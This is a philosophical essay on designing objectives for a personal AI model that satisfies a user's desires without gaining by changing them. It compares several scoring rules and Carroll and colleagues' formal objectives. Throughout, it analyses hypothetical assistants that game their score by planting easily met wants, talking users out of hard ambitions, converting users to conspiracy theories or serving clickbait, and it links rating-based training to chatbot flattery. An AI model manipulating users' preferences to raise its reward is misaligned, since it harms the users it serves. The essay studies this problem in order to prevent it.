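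Designers could match the scales by stipulation. For each moment, they would give 0 to the outcome Mara would then like least, give 1 to the one she would like most, and score the rest in proportion. Philosophers call this the Zero-One Rule. Pettigrew (2018) discusses it in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, along with several other ways to compare what a person values at different times.

If the assistant made Mara want everything ten times as much, her score would stay the same, and no craving could add more than 1 to any moment. Parfit's drug would therefore no longer produce a huge total. But the assistant can still raise her score by strengthening some wants and leaving others alone. Suppose a moment scores 0 when she gets nothing she wants and 1 when she gets all of it. If her fifty satisfied desires for puzzles each have an intensity of 3 and her frustrated desire for the novel has an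 intensity of 9, each moment scores 150 ÷ 159 = 0.94. If the assistant raises the intensity of each puzzle desire to 10, each moment scores 500 ÷ 509 = 0.98.

At any one moment, then, the rule differs from averaging only in where it puts zero, and it has the same faults. If Mara wants only the novel and isn't getting it, she scores 0. If she also gains a hundred strong wants for things that are already the case, she scores 1,000 ÷ 1,009 = 0.99.

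Some of this depends on how the designers choose the ends of the scale. If they use only outcomes that the assistant could bring about, a want for the number of fish in the Amazon to be even cancels out, because it is satisfied in all of those outcomes and so adds the same amount at the top and the bottom. This is an improvement, but Mara's want to live near a bakery still counts, because she could move house. The assistant would be limited to planting wants for things that are true but could have been otherwise, of which there are many.

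The rule also makes every moment equally important. Suppose that on Monday evening Mara mildly prefers tea to coffee and has no other wants, and on Tuesday evening she has a severe toothache and wants only for it to stop. Making the tea on Monday and stopping the toothache on Tuesday each raise that evening's score from 0 to 1. The only apparent reason to accept this is to keep the assistant from tampering with the intensity of wants, and the rule doesn't fully prevent that.

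### Making each further want count for less

Perhaps the fiftieth puzzle shouldn't count for as much as the first. Suppose the novel and the first small want count in full, and each further small want earns 5% or 10% less than the one before:

| Plan | Score at 5% | Score at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The novel alone | 180 | 180 |
| The novel and ten small wants | 662 | 571 |
| Fifty small wants and no novel | 928 | 417 |
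| Novel talked away, 47 small wants | 1,092 | 596 |

At 5% the assistant still prefers the fifty puzzles to the novel, but at 10% it prefers the novel. The switch happens between 7% and 8%. So diminishing returns can stop the assistant from trading the novel for puzzles, if the designers happen to pick a steep enough rate. They don't stop it from using spare effort to plant wants, since even at 10% the fiftieth puzzle adds a third of a point. In both columns, the highest-scoring plan is to get rid of the ambition.

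The assistant can also get around a discount on the number of wants by making each one stronger. If the small wants have an intensity of 10 instead of 3, fifty of them without the novel score 1,810 at the 10% rate, while the novel and ten small wants together score 1,483.

The designers could discount or cap the total credit for satisfied wants, so that past a certain point neither more wants nor stronger ones add to the score. Debits would still count in full. But once the assistant has reached the ceiling with easily satisfied wants, it can improve the score only by reducing frustration, as under the debit rule. It gains 180 whether it gets the novel written or talks Mara out of it, and talking her out of it takes less effort. The ceiling would also give it little reason to prolong the video game craving once her other wants had reached the limit, though it would still have good reason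 to do so before then.

The discount causes problems even when nobody is manipulating anyone. Suppose a mother of four wants each of her children to do well. If each want counts 10% less than the one before, starting with her eldest child, the youngest's happiness counts for 73% as much as the eldest's. The designers would presumably exempt children and keep the discount for puzzles, but if they could reliably tell which wants deserve full credit, they could score wants on that basis and wouldn't need the discount.

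### Adding up the years of a life

The adjustments so far change how wants are counted. Philosophers who write about prudence have argued more about how to judge a whole life from how well someone is doing in each period. In *The (Im)possibility of Prudence*, Moreno lists the main answers and who defends them. Henry Sidgwick and, more recently, Price would maximise the total. Bricker and Pettigrew would maximise an average over time, and Donald Bruckner defends rules that protect the worst periods.

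Bricker's case against the total concerns a man who has had a very successful life and learns that he has an incurable cancer. He can live through a final year of mental and physical deterioration or end his life now. He has always thought, and always will think, that such a year has no value. Bricker supposes that he lives 51 years in the first case and 50 in the second, and that in every year he rates the longer life at 100 and the shorter at 101. The longer life has the higher total, 5,100 against 5,050, because his earlier successes still add points in the extra year. Yet he prefers the shorter life at every moment of both. The average matches his preference, with 101 for the shorter life and 100 for the longer.

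This is a good argument against summing a person's ratings of a whole life year by year, but averaging doesn't change the ranking of Mara's plans. They all last 20 years, so dividing by 20 gives 9, 39 and 141, and the fifty puzzles still score highest. As Moreno points out, totals and averages can rank lives differently only when the lives differ in length.

Moreno objects that when lives differ in length, Bricker's averaging rule violates Dominance Addition, which is roughly the condition that improving every existing period of a life and adding more good periods can't make the life worse. Compare fifty years at a level of 10 with fifty years at 11 followed by thirty quieter ones at 5. The second life averages 8.75, so the rule ranks it lower, even though it is better in each of the first fifty years and adds thirty pleasant ones. An assistant that averaged over years would give a life a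 lower score for including an ordinary, contented old age.

Bricker treats making your preferences conform to the world as half of prudence, not as a loophole. The other half is making the world conform to your preferences. The obvious worry is a complacency pill that makes anyone who takes it completely satisfied with their life from then on, whatever happens. Bricker's rule appears to recommend the pill even to people who find the idea abhorrent.

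Bricker answers that a sharp enough break in someone's preferences is tantamount to death, so the satisfied person who wakes up afterwards may not be the one who took the pill. Bricker also suspects that identity comes in degrees, and says that a full theory would have to account for them. This might protect people from the pill, or from Zinke's machine. It helps much less against an assistant that adds one puzzle at a time over several years, because Mara never changes more at any one time than people normally do.

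Maximin ranks lives by their worst period. Moreno illustrates prudence with a visit to the dentist, which gives levels of −5 now and 10 later, while staying away gives 10 now and −50 later. Going is better under maximin, as it would be under any reasonable rule. But if staying away gave −4 both now and later, maximin would favor staying away, even if going led to a level of 1,000 later, because −4 is better than −5.

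Applying maximin to years doesn't protect the novel either. Suppose Mara counts as frustrated during the years she spends writing it. In her worst year she scores −9 with the novel alone, 21 with the novel and ten puzzles, and 141 with fifty puzzles and no novel. A designer could instead apply maximin to wants, scoring her life by whichever want is worst satisfied. Then no number of puzzles could make up for losing the novel. But her brother's silence would keep her score at its lowest whatever the assistant did, so the assistant would have no reason to help her with anything else.

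Bruckner's own version, Minimax Regret, measures how much each period would lose compared with the alternatives and minimizes the largest loss. Moreno notes that it isn't transitive, so one life can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. No single score can represent such a ranking, which makes it awkward to train an assistant on.

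Moreno argues that trouble of this kind is unavoidable. A life is a series of periods at different levels of well-being, much as a population is a collection of people at different levels, so the paradoxes of population ethics have counterparts within one life. Moreno proves that an impossibility theorem of Gustaf Arrhenius's also applies to lives, so no ranking of lives can meet all of a set of plausible conditions. One response is to accept the very repugnant conclusion, which says that enough barely good periods can outweigh both the loss of an excellent life and the addition of terrible suffering. Mara's fifty puzzles are a milder case of this, since they come out ahead only because there are so many of them.

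Another response, which Moreno adapts from Jacob Nebel, is that some levels of well-being are so high that no amount of a lower level can match them. If writing her novel put Mara above such a threshold, no number of satisfied desires for puzzles could make up for not writing it. But the assistant could still look for something less laborious that she might come to want just as much.

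## Counting only wants the assistant did not cause

The rules in the previous section score a want the same way wherever it came from. In *Social unity and primary goods*, the political philosopher John Rawls objected that any theory which does this reduces people to "bare persons", ready to take up any new convictions and aims, and abandon their attachments and loyalties, whenever this promises more satisfaction overall. The assistant treats Mara as a bare person when it swaps her novel for fifty puzzles.

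The philosopher Brian Barry replied in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989) that this depends on what we mean when we say that satisfying desires is good. If we mean that people should have as many satisfied desires as possible, Rawls is right. But Barry thought it more plausible to mean that it is good for people to get the things they actually want. On this reading, we favour making desires satisfied but are neutral about making satisfied desires. (The wording echoes a slogan of Jan Narveson's about population, which favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people.)

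A footnote in Barry's paper describes a film in which an unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil to become a success. The Devil puts him into the body of an already successful rock star, and he takes over that career. The songwriter presumably wanted people to start liking his own songs.

A designer could follow Barry by scoring the assistant only on wants it did not cause. The assistant then scores 180 if Mara writes her novel, whether or not it also plants ten small wants, and −180 if it plants fifty small wants and she doesn't write the novel. Talking her out of the novel also scores −180, if the ambition stays on the list after she has lost it. So the assistant gains 360 by helping her write and nothing by planting or deleting wants. No choice of credits and debits could achieve this unless the score depended on where wants came from.

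### Reactive and proactive theories

Philosophers call a desire theory proactive if giving someone a new satisfied desire benefits them, and reactive if the only way to benefit people is to satisfy desires they in some sense already have. The summing objective is proactive. Zinke distinguishes between matching wants to the world by changing the world and doing so by changing the wants. Under a reactive theory, only changing the world earns credit.

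Some examples strongly favour the reactive view. Fehige imagines painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her wish for that. We don't seem to have done Kate a favour. Connie Rosati argues more generally that what is good for you has to suit you. If a hypnotist gets you to care about something, it may match your desires afterwards, but only because the hypnotist has made you fit it.

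Wants also seem to differ from beliefs in that we are supposed to change our beliefs to fit the world, but change the world to fit our wants. If you wrongly believe that your neighbour's door is green, painting it green would make the belief true but would miss the point of having beliefs. Changing a want to match whatever is available similarly seems to miss the point of wanting things.

On the other side, a reactive theory has trouble explaining why death is bad for a carefree teenager who has no plans. Most of what a longer life would give the teenager is the satisfaction of desires they don't have yet. Also, giving someone a new desire and then frustrating it seems to harm them, so by symmetry, giving them a new desire and satisfying it should do them good.

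If induced wants don't count at all, the assistant can leave Mara longing for a flat in Paris that she will never afford, with no loss to its score. A sensible amendment is to count induced wants only when they are frustrated. If she longs for the flat with an intensity of 8 for 20 years, the assistant loses 160. It can never gain by giving her the longing, but once she has it, the assistant has a reason to get her the flat or help her get over it. This is the debit rule limited to wants the assistant caused. The reward for deleting wants is much less worrying here, because an assistant that talks Mara out of wanting the flat is mostly undoing a problem it caused.

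### Why a reactive theory is hard to state

Even someone who likes the reactive view should probably accept that once Mara loves puzzles, a friend who gives her a puzzle book does her some good, however she came to love them. They should probably say the same of her sister, who learns in November that the assistant will have Mara hooked by Christmas, can't stop it, and buys her the book right away. But both judgments seem to count the induced want, which a reactive theory was supposed to leave out.

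Fehige's antifrustrationism can accept both, because it counts the induced want as a negative, which getting the book cancels. But that theory has the drawbacks we have already discussed, and philosophers have considered several alternatives.

One option is to exclude wants with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis, advertising or resignation to a lack of options. The puzzle book would then never do Mara any good, which is hard to accept. The theory would still not be neutral about wants with the right kind of cause, so an assistant barred from using hypnosis could raise its score through friendly recommendations.

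Another approach is to judge every life Mara could have had by the wants she actually has. If the assistant never introduces her to puzzles, she misses nothing. If it does, and she comes to want them, getting puzzles counts as a benefit, but it would have counted just as much in a life where she never came to want them. This lets us deny that creating the want was what benefited her. But it also implies that Mara would have gained from puzzles she had no interest in. Eden Lin points out that someone could even count as well off in a life that frustrated every desire they would have had in it. The approach also doesn't help in training, because whatever the assistant tries in a training run actually happens in that run. The wants it creates there are therefore actual wants, and it still gets credit for satisfying them.

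We could instead count only the wants Mara has when we make the judgment. The puzzles then do her no good before she wants them and some good afterwards. But this makes the value of her whole life depend on when we ask, even if every fact about it stays the same. The sister's purchase in November would count for nothing, and so would saving for the retirement of someone who doesn't yet care about it.

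Asking what Mara would want after careful, informed reflection doesn't help much. If we ask only about the present Mara, we face the same problems as before. If we also ask about the later Mara, she may have reflected carefully on her puzzles and decided she likes them.

In the most promising version, whether a want counts depends on who is choosing. Anyone deciding whether to create a want must leave it out, and everyone else may count it. The assistant must ignore the puzzle want when deciding whether to introduce it, but it can count the want once it exists, and the sister can count it in November. This fits both judgments, but it implies that how well Mara's life goes depends on who is asking and when. It also implies, oddly, that if Mara has no control over whether she acquires the want, she should regard it as a benefit even though the assistant that gives it to her should not.

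That is a serious problem for a theory of well-being but a much smaller one for a designer, who is instructing a single agent and doesn't have to say how well Mara's life goes from every point of view.

Dale Dorsey separates the two questions in a similar way. On his view, your self-interested reasons are to satisfy the desires you have independently of the act you are considering, even if another act would make you better off by changing what you want. He imagines an athlete with Olympic ambitions and mixed prospects, who could take a pill that would make him perfectly content with basic competence at shuffleboard. Dorsey thinks taking it would be a tragedy. The obvious objection is that if it would be a tragedy, it's hard to believe the athlete would be better off. If he would be, it's strange that his self-interested reasons would favor refusing.

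A designer can avoid this puzzle by appealing to autonomy instead. But if autonomy is only weighed against the athlete's well-being, a large enough gain in shuffleboard satisfaction will outweigh it.

### Arneson's pill and the discount for new wants

Views that follow Barry are sometimes called preference-affecting. They count how a choice affects preferences that exist or will exist anyway, and give no credit merely for adding satisfied ones. A good test for these views is a pill that Richard Arneson imagined, which replaces his love of Sam, philosophy and mountain biking with tastes that are easier to satisfy.

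The argument for applying them to Arneson starts from the fact that he will have the new tastes only if he takes the pill, so refusing it leaves none of those tastes unsatisfied. His case differs from that of a young man who won't save for old age, because the old man's wants will exist whether or not the young one thinks about them. If we force the pill on Arneson, we act against attachments he really has.

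Supporters of this argument appeal to the Platinum Rule, the principle that we should treat people as they would have us treat them. We comply with it throughout if we leave Arneson alone, whereas forcing the pill on him breaks it at the time, and his later approval comes from tastes we gave him. This seems a good reason not to force the pill on him, but it is less clear that it shows the pill would make his life worse, which is what a reactive theory of well-being needs.

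A compromise is to count induced wants, but for less than original ones. For Mara, this works only with a very steep discount. The fifty small wants outscore the novel plus ten of them unless each induced want counts for less than 15% of an original one. If the assistant can instead give her maximum-intensity wants for things that are already true, each must count for less than about 2%. Even below that threshold, the assistant will use its spare effort to create them.

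### Three lists a designer could use

There are at least three ways to decide which of Mara's wants the assistant did not cause. The designers could list the wants she has on the day she gets the assistant. They could count only wants she will hold whatever the assistant does. Or they could use the inaction baseline and count the wants she would have had if the assistant had done nothing.

Suppose that, left alone, Mara would take up gardening in five years' time. The lists would treat her wants as follows:

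| What counts | The novel | The garden | The puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants she has on day one | Yes | No | No |
| Wants she holds whatever the assistant does | Only if it can't talk her out of it | Only if it can't prevent it | No |
| Wants on the inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Only if she would have found them anyway |

Counting only the wants Mara will have whatever the assistant does seems the most faithful version of Barry's idea, but it means that fewer wants count as the assistant becomes more persuasive. The assistant can talk Mara out of the novel for 5 units of effort, so her ambition depends on what it does. Strictly, only the part of the ambition that it couldn't remove would count. An assistant that could talk her out of anything would have almost no wants left to satisfy.

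Carroll and colleagues study formal objectives that correspond closely to the other two lists. In their model, in which the user's state of mind θ can change, the initial-reward objective judges every step by the state of mind the user started with:

Initial-reward score = Σ R(θ₀, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The natural-shift objective judges each step by the states of mind the user might have been in by then on the inaction baseline, weighted by their probability:

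Natural-shift score = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | doing nothing) × R(θ, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

If there is a 70% chance that Mara, left alone, would still want to write in year ten, her ambition counts that year at 70% of its intensity of 9, or 6.3.

A third objective keeps the real-time score, which uses the wants the user has at each step, but bans influence. The assistant may choose only policies that meet this condition:

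P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | doing nothing)

None of these objectives would convert Bob, who starts out hating conspiracy theories. They do less well in other cases. The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob and for two other users, a would-be poet called Derek and a reader who still trusts the headlines:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | The trusting reader |
|---|---|---|---|
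| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News until the last step |
| Initial-reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Real-time with a ban on influence | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

### Early wants get locked in

The initial-reward objective works for Bob only because he was not yet a conspiracy theorist when the assistant met him. If he had been one from the start, the best policy would be to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later stopped believing them, the best policy would be to convert him back, whatever he wanted by then. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

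Maximising initial reward would also reverse the robot's incentive in the cooking game. The robot that maximised real-time reward had a reason to block the plates, so that the person would learn to love onions. Suppose instead that the robot maximises initial reward and the person starts out caring only about plates. If the person puts a single onion in a pot, their taste will move halfway towards onions and they may deliver fewer plates. So the robot has a reason to block the onions, even when using one would help with the soup.

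A less artificial case is a therapy chatbot that learns its user's values at the start of treatment. If the user endorses an unhealthy way of thinking then, the chatbot will encourage it, even if the user was about to question it. People tend to start therapy when their judgment about such things is not at its best.

Updating the list from time to time doesn't necessarily help. Carroll and colleagues point out that a user whose wants are locked in may simply repeat them when asked again. Updating also lets in wants that the assistant caused. If the designers draw up a new list every January, Mara's puzzles will be on it by the second year. An assistant trained on its total over many years would learn to create wants in December so that they are counted on the next list.

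The natural-shift objective avoids lock-in when the user would have changed without the assistant, but it too depends on when the baseline starts. Carroll and colleagues also consider an assistant that makes a new plan at every step, with a new baseline starting from the user's current state of mind. Suppose Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist. The assistant uses his current preferences to evaluate the first step of the new plan, so it shows him another conspiracy theory. It plans to stop from the second step on, because he would have recovered by then if left alone. But when the second step arrives, Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, so the assistant makes a new plan that again delays stopping by one step. Since this happens at every step, it never stops.

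### The assistant can still change the user as a means

The assistant can have a reason to change the user's wants even if those changes don't affect the score. Derek's case, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, is an example. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. The assistant could motivate him, but if he does become a poet, he will hate it.

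The initial-reward objective scores every step by Derek's original desire to write poetry. So the best policy is to make him a poet and then keep encouraging him to remain one, although each step is worth −10 under his new preferences. The assistant doesn't count this loss, which reaches −300 after thirty steps. The natural-shift objective has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone. The assistant has no incentive to make him hate poetry, but also none to avoid doing so.

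In another example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is rather implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can get him to drink two by changing what he wants. It makes him anxious about dehydration, so he aims for three. His original self scores this outcome at 0, up from −1, but his new self, who is anxious and still missing his target, scores it at −5.

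In the trusting-reader example, an assistant with the real-time objective stops serving clickbait over a longer horizon because the reader's later disappointment counts. With the initial-reward or natural-shift objective, it serves clickbait indefinitely, because both use the preferences of a reader who still trusts the headlines. The first uses the reader's original preferences, and the second uses those the reader would have had after seeing only news, which would never have caused disillusionment. So a rule meant to stop the assistant from benefiting by changing people can also make it ignore the harm it has done them.

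Counting induced wants when they are frustrated would help with all three. Derek's wish to give up poetry is an induced want, and so is Charlie's wish to drink a third unit. If the assistant had to subtract these frustrated wants, it would make Derek a poet only if his original ambition outweighed his later misery. That may still be the wrong decision, but it would at least take account of the later Derek, who alone has to live with it.

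### A ban often leaves only inaction

A ban on influence protects Derek, since the assistant can't make him a poet without changing what he wants. It is also the only one of these objectives that removes the incentive for influence by definition. The trouble is how little it permits. Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies for five examples, and under the ban every one of them amounts to doing nothing. (For the trusting reader, they treat showing the news as doing nothing.)

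This result is less damning than it sounds, because the examples offer few choices besides influencing the user and leaving them alone. A real assistant could book a dentist's appointment without changing anyone's outlook. But the condition is extremely strict, because a state of mind in this model includes beliefs and moods as well as wants. The assistant would violate it just by telling Mara that it might rain.

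Even if the designers applied the ban only to wants, it would prevent a lot of ordinary help. Suppose Mara, left alone, would get discouraged and stop wanting to write in year four. The ban requires her wants to develop just as they would have without the assistant. So the assistant has to let her give up, and it can't read her drafts in year three if a kind word would keep her going. If finishing a first novel would make her want to write a second, the assistant can't help her finish the first either.

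The ban also has a gap, because it compares how likely each sequence of states of mind is but ignores how those states match up with events in the rest of the world. Suppose Mara, left alone, is equally likely to fall in love with the seaside or the mountains next summer, and that one of them, equally likely to be either, will by then have become permanently cheaper to visit. The assistant could steer her towards whichever is cheaper. The chance that she ends up loving the seaside is still one half, so the assistant has kept to the ban while always giving her the want that is easier to satisfy. To close the gap, the designers would have to require her wants to be the same as on the baseline in each set of circumstances, which would make the ban even stricter.

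### Nobody observes the baseline

Once Mara has an assistant, nobody can observe what she would have wanted without it. Carroll and colleagues assume for their analysis that some action is equivalent to doing nothing, but accept that it may be hard to identify in practice. They think the idea is still useful for theory, and that designers should be especially careful about influence where the idea is especially hard to apply.

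Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify certain content also have to choose a baseline. They have compared these algorithms with a feed that shows the newest posts first, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. For Mara, the baseline could be having no assistant, having one that answers questions but never suggests anything, or using a competitor's product. The last may be the most realistic, but it is a bad choice because it would let each company excuse its own influence by pointing to the others'. If the competitor's assistant would have got Mara hooked on puzzles, her desire for puzzles is part of the baseline, and her own assistant gets full credit for supplying them.

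Designers would have to estimate the baseline from other people. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning how states of mind change by observing a large and varied group, assuming that people in the same state of mind change in the same ways. For an inaction baseline, the group would have to be people without assistants. If nearly everyone has one, and the assistants have made puzzles popular, the model will predict that Mara would probably have taken up puzzles anyway.

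A small error of this kind can bring back the original problem. Suppose the model wrongly gives each of fifty small wants some chance *p* of being on Mara's baseline. The assistant no longer has to induce them, so supplying each one takes 1 unit of effort. If it helps with the novel, it can supply only twenty of them and must leave thirty frustrated, which scores 180 − 600*p*. If it ignores the novel and supplies all fifty, it scores 3,000*p* − 180. The second score is higher whenever *p* is above 10%, and the assistant would then neglect Mara's novel in favor of pastimes she has never wanted.

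Even a correct baseline can be a bad one. Without the assistant, advertisers and chance would still shape what Mara wants, and she might take up smoking. All these rules treat the wants she would have had anyway as legitimate, and give the assistant no credit for new wants that would be good for her.

### Fixing how long and how strongly a want counts

Even a perfectly accurate list of original wants is not enough by itself. The score in the formula depends on which wants are included, how strong each one is, and how long it lasts, and the assistant can influence all three.

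Mara's craving for the video game is an original want, since a friend told her about the game. Suppose that, left alone, she would want it with an intensity of 5 for three months, and the assistant buys it for her at once. If the designers count the months in which she both wants the game and has it, the craving contributes 5 × 3 = 15. If the assistant keeps her interested for ten years, the craving contributes 5 × 120 = 600, and if it also doubles the intensity, 1,200, all without adding a want to the list. With frustrated wants, the assistant gains by shortening or weakening them. If it talks Mara out of the novel after one year, the loss, counted in years as before, falls from 180 to 9.

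So the designers also have to take each want's intensity and duration from the baseline:

Score = Σ I⁰ᵢ × D⁰ᵢ × Sᵢ

The raised zeros mark the values the want would have had if the assistant had done nothing. The assistant can therefore no longer change how much the game or the novel is worth by changing Mara's enthusiasm, and can only change how well each want is satisfied. The designers must also fix what each want is about, or the assistant could turn her ambition to write a good novel into an ambition to own one. The natural-shift objective fixes both, because it takes the user's whole state of mind from the baseline.

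Fixing everything at the baseline causes trouble with wants that end once they are satisfied. Suppose that Mara, left alone, would be hungry all morning. The assistant makes her breakfast at eight. At nine, the natural-shift objective still uses her baseline wants, which include food, so the assistant makes her another breakfast, and another at ten. Carroll and colleagues doubt that being full should count as a change in what someone wants, and the designers could avoid the extra breakfasts by treating hunger as a fact about Mara's situation. But the designers would have to make a similar decision about every want that fades once she satisfies it, including the one for the video game.

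One way to reduce the problem is to give the assistant credit only while Mara has a want that she would have had anyway, at the lower of its actual and baseline intensities. The assistant would then gain nothing by keeping her interested in the game after the third month, or by supplying it once she was bored. Frustrated wants would have to keep their full baseline weight, because otherwise the assistant could again gain by talking her out of them. But they would keep that weight however she lost them. If Mara has an honest conversation with the assistant in year two about how the book is hurting her family, and decides she would rather not write it, the assistant still loses 180.

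## Giving weight to what the user thinks of the change

Mara would presumably approve of giving up her novel after an honest talk about her family, but not if the assistant had tricked her into it. The designers could therefore let her opinion of a change affect the score. But the assistant can influence this opinion too, so much depends on when the designers ask her and exactly what they ask.

### Preferences about a whole life

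Parfit's answer to the addictive drug example was to count only global preferences, which are preferences about your life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once you were one you would prefer to be cured. Only these preferences count here, so the drug makes your life worse. Satisfying the morning cravings adds nothing, because you already took them into account when you formed a preference about the life that contains them.

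The theory also keeps the number of satisfied desires from deciding which life is better. Parfit compares fifty years of an extremely good life with an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If the good life scores 100 a year and the dull one scores 1, the dull one has the higher total after 5,000 years. But Parfit expected to prefer the fifty good years whichever life he led. Mara would probably likewise choose the life with the novel, whether the alternative contained fifty puzzles or five thousand.

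A simpler rule would ignore any desire that you would prefer not to have. This rule also handles the drug example, but Parfit rejects it because it implies that great pain can't be bad for you. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state. They would also prefer not to have this desire, since the state wouldn't be painful if they didn't dislike it. The rule would therefore ignore the desire, and an assistant that followed the rule would have no reason to fetch a painkiller.

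A designer could repair the rule by giving no credit for satisfying an unwanted desire but still subtracting points for frustrating one. Pain would then count against the score, and the addict's injections would earn nothing. However, this wouldn't protect Mara, who is happy to have each of her small wants but would object to the life they add up to. The designers therefore need to know what she thinks of that life.

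Global preferences also cause problems if they include preferences about "some part" of a life. The assistant could then plant one about how Mara spends her mornings over the next decade, another about her lunchtimes, and so on. The designers would do better to count only her preferences between whole lives.

A more serious problem is that the drug example is unusually easy. Parfit supposes that you would always regret the addiction, so your global preference is the same whether or not you become addicted. When your global preference would depend on which life you led, he compares how strong the preference would be in each life. If you would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party, but very glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear*, staying at home gives you the better evening. An assistant scored in this way would gain by making Mara very glad to have the life with the puzzles.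 One strong preference for that life would be enough, so the assistant would no longer need to plant fifty wants.

The assistant could also use Zinke's method and first change Mara's higher-order preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences. If there is no highest order to start from, the preference adjustment machine changes every order at once. An assistant that works through conversation can't do that, but it probably won't need to, since few people have preferences beyond the second or third order. On the earlier figures, getting Mara not to mind the change takes 2 units of effort and talking her out of the novel takes 5, for a total of 7, compared with 80 for helping her write it.

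Carroll and colleagues mention a theory by the economist David George for judging changes in what people want by their second-order preferences, meaning what they want to want. The theory still works if those second-order preferences change, as long as they don't change in tandem with the wants. This may be a reasonable assumption about soft drink advertising, which seldom tries to alter people's opinions of advertising, but it isn't reasonable for an assistant that scores higher by changing both people's wants and their second-order preferences.

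### Approval after the fact

People often learn what they think of a change by living with it, so it seems natural to ask them afterwards. Carroll and colleagues report that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed such a test for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Under this test, a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off.

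The corresponding objective for an assistant is the final-reward objective, which judges every step by the state of mind the user ends up in:

Final-reward score = Σ R(θ_H, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Carroll and colleagues expect the final-reward objective to give the assistant even more freedom to influence the user than the real-time objective does, because it ignores the user's earlier opinions. For example, Bob starts out hating conspiracy theories. Under the real-time objective, the assistant gains by converting him only if it looks at least three steps ahead. Under the final-reward objective, the converted Bob judges even the first showing and gives it +100, so the assistant gains even if it looks only one step ahead.

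Derek, who wants to be a poet but will hate being one, fares even worse under this objective. The best policy is to push him into poetry, keep him at it until the last step, and then stop. He then goes back to dreaming of being a poet, so he looks back with approval on his years of misery.

The standard method of training chatbots on human ratings partly resembles this objective. Raters judge a response after reading all of it, so they judge it in whatever state of mind it has produced. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter people, sound more authoritative than they should, or hide information, though they admit the comparison is somewhat stretched.

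Even without manipulation, approval after the fact is weaker evidence than it looks. Pettigrew discusses Deborah, who wants a baby but currently has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait. That is clearly a bad reason not to wait, because she would be just as glad to have had the other child. Her later gladness therefore gives her no reason to prefer either choice, and she now strongly prefers to wait.

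Being glad of a change also shows only how someone ranks two outcomes, not how good either one is. In another of Pettigrew's examples, you can read a bleak book or a frothy one, and you will be glad of whichever you choose. The bleak book will leave you so low that you give a low rating to having read it and an even lower one to the alternative. After the frothy one, you will rate your choice highly. If a company asked its users whether they were glad to have taken up puzzles, users in either reader's position would answer yes.

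Regret can mislead in the same way. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's examples, has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the book poor and regret writing it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will regret not writing it. The same could easily happen to Mara, and her disappointment with the finished book wouldn't show that the assistant had been wrong to help.

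### Letting each self judge its own life

There is still a good case for listening to the later self. Pettigrew imagines a laboratory cafeteria with two set menus. The first menu starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then serves you the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and then serves you the ice cream. Whichever menu you choose, you will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet. But you should obviously choose the first, because you will be eating something you love.

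Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, turns this idea into a general theory. Each possible version of a person has a say, but only about the life that version actually leads. To compare two lives, we ask how strongly you would favour the first while leading it and how strongly you would favour the second while leading that one. Suppose Mara would rate her possible lives as follows, with positive numbers for lives she favours and negative numbers for lives she is against:

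| Who is judging | The life with the novel | The life with the puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Mara with the novel | 8 | −6 |
| Mara with the puzzles, who misses writing | 9 | 3 |
| Mara with the puzzles, fully content | 5 | 9 |

If Mara would still miss her writing after taking up the puzzles, we compare 8 with 3, and the novel is better for her. If she would be fully content, we compare 8 with 9, and the puzzles are better. The −6 doesn't count in either case, because it comes from a version of Mara who never leads that life.

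Bykvist argues for this by comparing possible lives. Suppose you would detest one life while leading it, but would love another while leading it and have no regrets. It's hard to see why the second life should be any worse for you because you would have hated the thought of it had you led the first. He also considers someone who would prefer the first of two lives whichever they led, but would feel nothing about the first while living it and would be pleased with the second while living that. He holds that the second is better for them. This conflicts with the idea that a preference you would have in either life must determine which is better for you, and he is probably right about which life is better for this person.

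The theory can account for people who regret what they have missed. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie describes someone who is satisfied with their career but deeply regrets never having written a book that expressed their best ideas. McKerlie would subtract something for the regret. Bykvist replies that we have to ask what this person thinks of their life as a whole, which already includes the regret, so there is nothing left to subtract. For Mara this is a clear improvement on the summing objective, in which her regret was one want among many and four puzzles could outweigh it.

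The theory is therefore the strongest case for letting later attitudes count. But it would still reward an assistant for making Mara fully content with the puzzles, since that raises the relevant number from 3 to 9. Bykvist assumes that each version of a person holds the same attitudes throughout a life, and that these attitudes have already passed whatever tests of rationality and autonomy we think appropriate. He explicitly leaves open how to deal with conflicts over time, and with creating and satisfying new preferences. A planted contentment might fail a test of autonomy, but then Mara's protection would come from the test rather than the theory. Carroll and colleagues make a similar criticism of his earlier work on prudence, which they say relies on trusting the judgement of future selves, and that trust is questionable if somebody has been influencing those selves.

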